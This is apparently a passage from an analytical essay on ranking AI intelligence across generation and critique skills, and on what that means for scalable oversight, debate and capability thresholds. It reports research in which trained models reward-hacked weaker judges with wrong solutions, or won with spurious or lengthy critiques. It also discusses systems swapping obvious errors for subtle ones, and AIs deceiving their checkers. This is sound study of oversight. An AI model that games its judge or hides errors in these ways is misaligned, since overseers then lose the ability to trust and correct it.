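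Giving one skill priority and using the other only to break ties would avoid this result, but then a very small difference in the first skill would outweigh any difference in the second. If solving problems had priority, an agent who solved one more problem than a rival would rank higher even if the rival found 50 more errors. Hedden and Nebel accept such priorities for some concepts but don't think they solve the general problem.

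Hedden and Nebel argue that the theorem fails to distinguish two kinds of change. Suppose all the numbers for generation double. The examiners may have switched to a smaller unit, or the agents may really have become twice as far apart. A switch of unit shouldn't affect the overall ranking, but a real change might. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the theorem requires the same ranking in both. Hedden and Nebel instead let rules use quantities with units, such as 5 kilograms rather than 5. A rule could then count a 100-point Elo lead as equal to one place in the expert's list, and anyone who changed the units would convert the figures.

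This removes the impossibility, but it allows an enormous number of rules, and Hedden and Nebel deliberately don't defend any one of them. Somebody still has to decide how much a gain in one skill counts against a loss in another.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose a principled source of weights. They test an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions. The intelligence of an agent π is

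Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, which is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Every agent gets one number, so the result is a total order.

They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. When an intelligence test includes the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected next number is 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but people consider 10 the intelligent answer because the rule behind it is simpler. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well on a measure that gives simple environments the most weight.

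The formula gives sensible results in extreme cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns high rewards in chess but few elsewhere, so its total is very low. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher, because it learns a little in a great many environments.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. It is hard to see why simplicity should determine how much a skill matters. One of Legg and Hutter's environments rewards the agent for alternating between "up" and "down", and it would count for far more than checking proofs. The measure is also hard to apply, since no program can compute K exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a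 practical test from it is not straightforward.

A one-bit difference in program length can reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose only two environments mattered, one that rewards solving problems and one that rewards finding errors, and that the agents' rewards matched their test scores. If the two environments' programs were equally long, the weights would be equal and B would rank higher. If the problem-solving environment's program were one bit shorter, problem solving would count twice as much as error finding, with a weight of 0.67, and A would rank higher.

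A program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the environment. This hardly matters when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but a ten-bit change in K changes an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000, and a one-bit change is enough to reverse the ranking of A and B.

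Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that changing the reference machine can take an agent from the top score to nearly zero. The most intelligent agent on any given reference machine is AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. Leike and Hutter design an environment that gives no reward ever again to an agent that starts with AIXI's first action, and full reward to an agent that starts with any other. They then choose a new reference machine that gives this environment, for example, 99.9% of the weight. On the new machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. They also prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, comes as close as you like to the top score on some machine.

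A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine. Sensible choices of machine may well all rank a general learner above Deep Blue, but two of them could rank a pair as close as A and B in opposite orders.

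Dominance can't rank all agents either. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment leads both to that situation and then rewards only the first agent's action, while another rewards only the second's. C dominates A because we compared them on only two skills.

### Letting the environments vote

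Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of skills. Alexander avoids this assumption by treating an infinite list of environments as voters in an election between agents. Each environment counts as a vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it. With infinitely many voters, some rules satisfy Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions without making any single voter a dictator.

Such a rule specifies which sets of environments are winning coalitions. An agent is more intelligent than another if the environments where it earns more form a winning coalition. Mathematicians call a suitable collection of coalitions an ultrafilter. It has to meet four requirements:

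- the empty set doesn't win;
- adding environments to a winning coalition leaves it winning;
- the environments that two winning coalitions share also form a winning coalition;
- for every set of environments, either that set wins or all the remaining environments together do.

These requirements guarantee a total order. For any two agents, each environment is one where the first wins, the second wins or they tie, and exactly one of these three sets of environments is a winning coalition. The order is transitive because if X beats Y on one winning coalition and Y beats Z on another, X beats Z on the environments the two coalitions share, which also form a winning coalition. To avoid a dictator, the ultrafilter must be "free", meaning that no single environment is a winning coalition by itself.

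Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write one down, so nobody can use one to check whether A or B ranks higher. Under a free ultrafilter, doing better in only finitely many environments is also never enough to rank higher. Two agents' results on any finite number of tests, including every benchmark ever run, therefore can't determine which ranks higher.

The size of a win doesn't count either, so an advantage of 10,000 in one environment matters no more than an advantage of 0.00001. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all of an environment's rewards by a constant gives an equivalent environment. But suppose a team acts as A in some environments and as B in the others, choosing between them by what it has observed. Alexander proves that the team always ranks exactly level with A or with B. This is hard to accept, because a team that used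 A to solve problems and B to find errors would have A's 80 and B's 75. It would match each member at one skill and beat it at the other, yet still tie with at least one of them in the ranking.

The theorem also doesn't remove the arbitrary choice, because different ultrafilters can rank A and B in opposite orders. Alexander suggests the choice of ultrafilter might represent many hidden parameters, such as how much risk an agent should take. Those parameters are much like the weights the method was supposed to avoid.

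### Incomparable, on a par or vaguely ranked

The first section used C to argue that A and B aren't tied, even if no rule settles their order. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument because it works with a much smaller improvement than C's. Suppose A solves 81 problems instead of 80, which makes it slightly more intelligent than before. If A and B had been exactly equal, A would now be ahead of B. Hardly anybody would say that it is, so A and B weren't equal, even though neither seemed more intelligent than the other.

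Joseph Raz concludes from cases like this that some things are incomparable. On that view, the question of which of A and B is more intelligent has no answer.

Ruth Chang thinks such pairs can be compared. B is clearly more intelligent than an agent that solves 10 problems and finds 50 errors. Improving that agent one problem at a time until it solves 80 turns it into A. If A and B are incomparable, one of those added problems must have made the comparison impossible. Under the dominance rule it is the 61st, since B is at least as good on both skills until then. Chang finds it implausible that so small a change could have this effect. She concludes that A and B are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

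John Broome and others reply that either one agent is more intelligent or the two are equal, but it is vague which. Suppose again that "intelligent" allows any weight for generation from 0.4 to 0.7. A is more intelligent at every weight above 5/9, B is at every weight below it, and they are equal at exactly 5/9, so one of the three relations holds at every weight. On this view, the small-improvement argument fails because "not clearly more intelligent" does not mean "not more intelligent".

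For the same reason, one extra problem doesn't settle the matter. If A solves 81 problems, the weight at which the order changes moves from 0.556 to 0.543. That changes the ranking for only about 4% of the allowed weights, and the rest still give conflicting rankings.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden favour vagueness, partly because such comparisons have blurred boundaries. If A's critique score rises one point at a time from 0 to 75, A goes from clearly less intelligent than B to clearly more intelligent, but no single point seems to make the difference. If the allowed weights run from 0.4 to 0.7, the comparison is unclear for scores from 29 to 61. Even those limits look too exact, because the range of allowed weights is itself vague.

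Chang objects that people treat vague cases differently from hard comparisons. If it is unclear whether somebody is bald, we can decide to call them bald, and nothing further needs settling. But somebody who chose between two careers by stipulating that one was better would feel that they hadn't answered the real question. The objection is more convincing for careers than for A and B, because once we know both agents' scores and what each skill is worth for a given job, it is hard to say what is left to discover about which is more intelligent.

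Vagueness therefore seems the best account of such pairs. It preserves a total order in a weak sense, since every precise meaning of "intelligent" gives one. But it doesn't determine which of those orders is correct, so it doesn't support the claim that A is really more intelligent than B.

### A purpose can supply the weights

An employer can often derive the weights from the job. Suppose a company receives 30 problems and 40 faulty solutions a month, and gains $100 for each problem solved and $50 for each error found. Generation is worth up to $3,000 a month and critique up to $2,000, so generation's weight is 0.6. The company can expect $3,400 a month from A and $3,300 from B. If each error found were worth $70 instead, generation's weight would fall to 0.52, and the company could expect $3,800 from A and $3,900 from B.

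These weights aren't arbitrary, because the company can get them wrong and lose money. The job also solves the problem of the 100 obvious errors, because the test should include such errors if they are common in the company's work and leave them out if they never come up.

The purpose of a ranking can change how the two scores are combined, as well as how much each one counts. The company adds the separate gains from solving and checking, but when each agent checks its own answers, the check multiplies the odds that an answer is right, as an earlier section showed. No single pair of weights for adding the two scores would therefore suit every job.

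An agent that came top on a universal measure could still be the wrong choice for a particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes this point about AIXI, which starts with no special knowledge of our world, so nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving. Google's self-driving system would nevertheless do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Alexander's method can also be made specific to one task. If all the voting environments are games of chess, it compares agents' skill at chess.

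Some purposes are too loosely defined to settle every comparison. "Helping with research" might only limit generation's weight to between 0.4 and 0.7, which is enough to rank C above A and B but not to rank A against B. A research group could narrow that range by recording how often it needs new ideas and how often it needs errors caught. Someone who wants to know which agent is more intelligent, with no particular purpose in mind, can't do this. They could average over all possible purposes, but they would first have to decide how much each one counts.

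## What follows for people and weaker models that oversee stronger ones?

Choosing an overseer for an AI system doesn't require a general ranking of intelligence, because the job has fairly clear requirements. Scalable oversight means methods that people or weaker models use to supervise stronger AI systems. Overseers only have to reject the system's wrong answers, and a weaker solver may be good at that. Oversight would look hopeless if they had to produce the answers themselves.

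### How many errors must an overseer reject?

Suppose a company uses only the answers that an overseer accepts, and wants a share T of them to be correct. The system gets a share p of its answers right. As an earlier section showed, a check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by TPR / (1 − TNR), so the company meets its target if

p/(1 − p) × TPR/(1 − TNR) ≥ T/(1 − T).

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, its overseer accepts 95% of its correct answers, and the target is for 99% of accepted answers to be correct. The odds that an answer is correct start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 99 to 1, so the overseer's check must multiply them by 11. The overseer can therefore accept at most 0.95/11, or about 8.6%, of the system's wrong answers, which means it has to reject at least 91.4% of them.

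In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 17% of a stronger model's wrong answers in mathematics, compared with 68% of a weaker model's. An overseer that rejected 17% of wrong answers would raise accuracy from 90% to about 91%, while one that rejected 68% would raise it to 96%.

The condition doesn't depend on how well the overseer solves problems. If two overseers both accept 95% of correct answers, one that solves 40% of the problems and catches 92% of the errors meets the target, while one that solves 95% of the problems but catches 80% of the errors misses it.

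A better system can be harder to oversee. If the system is right 95% of the time, the overseer needs to reject only 82% of its errors. But if those errors are subtler and the overseer's rejection rate falls from 91% to 75%, then 98.6% of the accepted answers are correct, slightly fewer than before.

Two weak overseers can replace a strong one if they miss different errors. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are correct, and each overseer accepts 95% of the correct ones and rejects 70% of the wrong ones, independently of the other. Then 98.9% of the answers that both accept are correct. If the two overseers always agree, the figure is 96.6%, the same as with one overseer.

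All this assumes that the rejection rate stays the same. Suppose an overseer rejects 90% of a system's errors, which is just short of the target. The rejected errors are all obvious, and the other 10% are too subtle for the overseer to catch. If the system learns to replace its obvious errors with subtle ones, the rejection rate drops to zero. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because a developer who trains a system on an overseer's verdicts rewards every error that the overseer accepts.

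### Is evaluating an answer easier than producing one?

AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how well overseers can check stronger systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that people can't check the plans of an AI much more capable than they are. The effects of a plan depend on a world that nobody fully understands, so people can't tell from reading it whether those effects will be good. If they could foresee all the effects, the AI would be weaker than people in that area. The paper also argues that an AI that understands its situation could choose its outputs to deceive the people checking them.

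Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand from the design why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physics they don't know.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original proposal for AI debate, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that, in his experience of research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives little argument for this, but adds that AI systems will probably be able to recognise problems with ideas and suggest changes well before they can double the pace of AI research, so people wouldn't have to evaluate everything alone.

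The air conditioner example also supports Christiano's position. A thirteenth-century buyer with a power supply could switch it on and feel the cold air without understanding the design. Trying something out is often far easier than inventing it. But testing doesn't help if the first trial could be catastrophic or the harm takes years to appear, and Yudkowsky worries mainly about plans like that.

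John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks evaluation is usually hard, even for ordinary purchases. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says that anyone who researched a random household object in depth would usually find faults worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix these faults. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI. The post also gives the example of a product that fails after 100 workers each build one part of it. Even afterwards, a worker may be unable to tell whether their own part caused the failure.

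These examples show that evaluation can be hard, but not that it is harder than generation. A buyer who misses a refrigerator's faults would have far more trouble building a better one. One commenter on Wentworth's post adds that buyers have limited time and can still benefit from a product with faults they didn't notice.

Christiano and Wentworth could therefore both be right, because evaluation may be easier than generation but still not easy enough. An overseer who catches 60% of errors may have a much easier task than the system and still fall far short of 91%.

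The disagreement is largely about which tasks matter. Christiano's claim is most convincing for research and engineering, where people can repeat experiments and recover from mistakes. Wentworth and Yudkowsky are more convincing about tasks where the overseer doesn't know what to look for, can't recover from a failed trial, or faces a system that hides its errors.

Software can belong to either group, because bugs are often hard to find but easy to confirm, as with the faulty sorting program described earlier. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike therefore suggests having another model point out possible bugs, so people only have to judge whether each is real.

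An overseer can also demand answers in a form that is easier to check. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but an overseer who sees only the product may find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the answer includes the primes, the overseer only has to multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime.

### Letting another model find the error

Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, and McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs*, gave people critiques written by models. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, these critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and model-written code, although the critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better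 critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Oversight therefore gets easier as models grow only if the improvement in their critiques outweighs the added difficulty of criticising their answers.

A critic that rarely objects is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model trained to critique by imitating examples accepted 98.8% of correct answers but rejected only 11.4% of wrong ones, so its approval would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by only about 1.1. Adding a reward for accurate critiques raised the share of wrong steps it caught from 31.6% to 57.3%, still far below 91%, with GPT-5-mini deciding which steps were wrong.

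### Debate can narrow a dispute to one step

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge decides which is right. Ideally, the systems narrow the disagreement until the judge can settle it.

Suppose one debater claims that 1,024 numbers add up to a certain total and the other disagrees. The judge asks both for the total of the first 512. If their answers differ, the judge asks about the first half of those. If they agree, the mistake must be in the second half, so the judge looks there. After ten rounds, the debaters disagree about a single addition, which the judge can check without adding up the rest. The honest debater, however, must be able to add all 1,024 numbers correctly.

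The early theory assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras dropped this assumption in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with far more. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), this change limits the method to a smaller class of problems.

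*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes one version of debate, for computations that involve chance. One debater claims that the computation will output "yes" at least two thirds of the time, and supports the claim by stating the probability of each successive bit in the record of the computation. The other can challenge the probability stated for any bit. The judge examines only that probability, using an outside source such as human judgment. The method is "doubly efficient" because the debaters' work stays manageable and the judge consults the source relatively few times. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort by how many bits of the debate transcript the judge must read, and concludes that very little human judgment may be enough even for complex tasks.

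A dishonest debater might still win with a long argument whose flaw nobody can locate. The honest debater may verify that the conclusion is false but fail at critique because it cannot say which step is wrong. Prover-estimator debate is meant to solve this problem. Another difficulty is that many of the tasks people want done have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out. On those tasks, the debaters may never reach a step that the judge can simply check.

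### Debate helps when the critic is better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested a short form of debate on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic running on the same model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution to the judge without a critic. The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong solutions.

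| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems the proposer solves | Problems the judge solves | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

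The third gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, but it remained statistically significant. The last two gains were indistinguishable from zero. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but it judged much better with a critic's help.

In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. Such an improvement matters more when judges already reject a larger share of wrong answers. Raising that share from 60% to 70% increases the odds that an accepted answer is correct by a third, while raising it from 85% to 95% triples them.

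In all five pairings, the proposer was better at judging solutions than at producing them, but debate helped in only three. In those three, the critic judged solutions more accurately than the unaided judge did, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one.

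The explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings. The critic's advantage and the judge's habit of checking always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Weak judges succeeded in the experiment by Marro and colleagues, but that doesn't help answer this question, since few of the objections they judged were wrong.

### People learned from debates but remained poor judges

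In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people without expertise in the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, taking three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the people started with a false general belief about the topic.

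After reading a debate, people chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% (p = .028). In another group, a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, and accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks. Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 did at the end. Random guessing would also have improved on their first result, and the final 57.6% isn't reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. A second group also read debates before discussing them with others, and the two groups combined scored 61.3%, which is clearly above chance. But if an overseer accepted 61% of a system's correct answers and rejected 61% of its wrong ones, accuracy would rise only from 90% for all the answers to about 93% for the accepted ones.

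Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. When people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgments were that confident. A company could act on the confident judgments and send the rest to someone else.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance (p = .068). Claude Sonnet 4 was still far more accurate than the people, but it probably already knew many of the answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of who would do better on questions that neither can answer.

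Carro and colleagues also assigned some AI judges true or false beliefs and had them discuss the debates in panels of seven. Panels of different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion, while panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop small enough to be chance. Adding more copies of the same judge is therefore a poor substitute for using judges who make different mistakes.

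### Training against a weaker judge

Training strains an overseer more than a single test does. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, an example of reward hacking.

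In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic of its own solutions. The judge voted eight times on each solution after reading the critique. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than in the version without a critic.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed 45% of the gap. Two percentage points is a small gain, but with the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued. That stability is probably more important, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop.

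Critics can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long texts. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Developers need to track how often the judge rejects wrong answers and how often it accepts correct ones, because a solver that exploits the judge lowers the first rate and a critic that exploits it lowers the second.

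When Kenton and colleagues made the judge even weaker, reward hacking began sooner, but letting the solver rebut the critique compensated for this. Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train their models on the verdicts, found that rebuttals made no difference, so rebuttals may be useful mainly during training.

### What if critique has its own rating?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimate how the chance of successful oversight depends on the ability gap between the overseer and the system. They predict a model's skill at overseeing from a single general rating. They assume this skill is flat for models too weak to do the task, then rises linearly with the rating, and levels off once more intelligence no longer helps. If the system's general rating is 400 Elo points above the overseer's, they estimate that oversight through debate succeeds 51.7%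 of the time.

If a single general rating predicts skill at overseeing, two models with the same rating should be equally good overseers. If critique has its own rating, they may differ a lot. Suppose skill at overseeing usually rises point for point with the general rating, and an overseer is rated 400 points below the system it oversees. By the Elo formula, it would succeed 9% of the time. If it were 300 points better at critique than its general rating suggests, it would succeed 36% of the time, and if it were 300 points worse, only 2%.

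Such differences matter even more in a chain of oversight, where each model oversees the next, slightly stronger one and every step has to succeed. Four steps that each succeed 90% of the time give an overall chance of success of 66%. If one of the four overseers is a poor critic and succeeds only half the time, that chance falls to 36%. A developer who chose overseers by general rating could easily include such a model. Choosing them by critique rating might do better than the scaling law predicts.

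Even a critique rating averages over many systems' errors, while the oversight condition depends on one system's errors. The developer could test the overseer directly on a sample of that system's known errors. If the overseer catches all of 34 errors, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 91% of errors like those. Raising the target from 99% to 99.9% would require the overseer to reject at least 99.1% of errors, and it would have to catch all of about 350 errors to give the same confidence.

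However, such a sample contains only errors that somebody has already found, so the overseer's true rejection rate is probably lower than the rate measured in the test.

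## What follows for capability thresholds?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which developers or governments require extra safeguards. They have to set it before they know which model will reach it, or what mix of skills that model will have. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tied each level to a set of safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead published the most ambitious safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following them alone.

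### Where the current thresholds draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each domain, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if AI progress runs at five times its 2024 speed for several months. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). It still applied the framework in September, when *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model, for cybersecurity.

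The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mostly describe work that people could do with a model, or that a model could do alone. A model crosses one of them if a well-funded team could use it in place of the rare specialists the team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's models cross the AI research threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible main cause.

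Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation by how much severe harm a model could add. It has two more levels for AI research. A model reaches the first if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

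The EU's AI Act has a much simpler criterion (current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page). It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each word piece the model reads. A model with 100 billion parameters would exceed that threshold after about 17 trillion word pieces.

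| Text | What the line depends on | Separate level for finding errors? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, compute criterion | A single quantity, training computation | No |
| OpenAI | Abilities in named domains, and the speed of AI progress | No, but the cybersecurity threshold includes finding flaws |
| Anthropic | Work completed with or by the model, and the speed of AI progress | No, but one weapons threshold includes "verification and validation" |
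| Google DeepMind | Added harm in named domains, and automated or faster AI research | No |

Cybersecurity is unusual because finding errors is itself the dangerous skill. An attacker looks for unknown security flaws in somebody else's software, and then has to devise a way to exploit them. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires both skills, so a model that found every flaw but couldn't exploit any would not meet it alone.

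### How a single score can misplace the line

Suppose a dangerous project succeeds only if somebody makes a good proposal and somebody then finds its flaws. If the two steps are independent, the project's chance of success is the product of the probabilities of success at each step. Model H is better at proposing and model J is better at finding flaws. A regulator requires extra safeguards once the project's chance of success reaches 0.5.

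| | Good proposal | Flaws found | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| H alone | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| J alone | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| H proposes, J checks | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

H and J cross the threshold only when used together, so an assessor who tests one model at a time would clear both. If the models belong to different companies, each company could follow its own framework carefully and still miss the danger.

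The figure for the pair assumes that J finds errors in H's proposals as often as in the proposals it was tested on. J may do worse, since strong models' errors are harder to catch, but the pair stays above the threshold as long as J finds at least 56% of H's errors.

A model can also cross a threshold without getting better at generation. If new training raises H's critique score from 0.3 to 0.6, its chance of success doubles to 0.54, but a test of proposals alone would show no change. Google DeepMind decides whether a new model version needs a full reassessment partly from its scores on general capability benchmarks. If those benchmarks hardly test critique, like the sets in the section on the general factor, the scores could fail to reflect such a change. The company may also run quick versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities, which might detect it.

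Averaging the two skills doesn't solve the problem. A model that scores 0.72 on both succeeds 52% of the time. A model that scores 0.98 and 0.48 has a slightly higher average, 0.73, but succeeds only 47% of the time. Any cut-off on the average that includes the first model also includes the second, even though the second is below the line.

AI companies are now arguing about a single score of this kind. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word piece. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely options. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the stage before a model learns from rewards.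 The logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, although they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on loss would treat them identically. Their difference arose after pretraining, which is also when DeepSeek's researchers trained their proof checker. A limit on pretraining loss could therefore miss a large gain in critique. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

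### A threshold is a region of skill profiles

Regulators can set a threshold without ranking H against J. They only have to decide which skill profiles, meaning pairs of scores for generation and critique, call for extra safeguards. If the safeguards apply to one profile, they should also apply to every profile that dominates it, because otherwise an improvement in a model's skills could exempt it from them.

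In the example, the region contains every profile whose two scores multiply to at least 0.5. A model with a generation score of 0.9 needs a critique score of at least 0.56 to be in the region, and a model with a generation score of 0.7 needs at least 0.72. A model that scores below 0.5 on either skill can't enter the region, however good it is at the other.

Google DeepMind comes close to this idea by defining a Critical Capability Level as the "minimal set of capabilities" that a model needs to cause severe harm. But several profiles can be minimal at once. Scores of 0.9 and 0.56 on the two skills are just enough, and so are 0.7 and 0.72, though neither profile is higher on both.

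The dominance condition also reduces the testing needed. Once a developer has found one model in the region, any model that scores at least as high on both skills is in it too. To rule out teams, the developer can take the best score on each skill among all the available models. If that combined profile is outside the region, no team of those models will be in it, unless working together makes the members better at a skill than any of them is alone. For H and J, the combined profile is 0.9 and 0.7, which is inside the region, so somebody should test the pair.

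The shape of the region depends on the danger. Suppose 40% of good proposals have no serious flaws and so need no critique. The chance of success is then g(0.4 + 0.6c), where g is the generation score and c the critique score. H now reaches 0.52 alone and J only 0.49, so H crosses the line and J doesn't, although J was closer to it before. A single number can still define a threshold if somebody designs it for one danger, as the product was. It is much less likely to work for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research together.

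Thresholds that depend on outcomes can break the condition. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies only once people have used a model to speed up AI progress, so two identical models could fall on opposite sides of it. Anthropic's rule about doubled progress has a similar effect. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it wouldn't consider the threshold crossed if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but a slowdown in other sources of progress kept the overall rate constant. A better model could therefore stay below the threshold even though a weaker one would have crossed it in a year with more new chips. Anthropic wrote the rule this way because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which depends on the whole research effort as well as on the model.

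### Automated AI research needs ideas and ways to reject them

Most new research ideas fail, which makes critique especially valuable. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas, of which 50 would work, and its checker accepts 90% of the good ones and rejects 80% of the bad ones. Then 45 good ideas and 190 bad ones pass, so 19% of the accepted ideas work. Doubling the number of good ideas to 100 out of 1,000 raises that share to 33%. Rejecting 99% of the bad ideas in the original set raises it to 83%.

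The supply of ideas matters more when experiments are quick and decisive. If a laboratory can find out within an hour whether a change makes training faster, it hardly needs a skilled critic, but it does need one when a test takes months or when an experiment seems to succeed because of a mistake in its design.

Measures of how much work AI does can't distinguish skill at finding answers from skill at finding errors. According to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), OpenAI says its AI agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. If people still catch most of the agents' failed ideas, OpenAI is some way from full automation, but it may be much closer if the agents catch their own.

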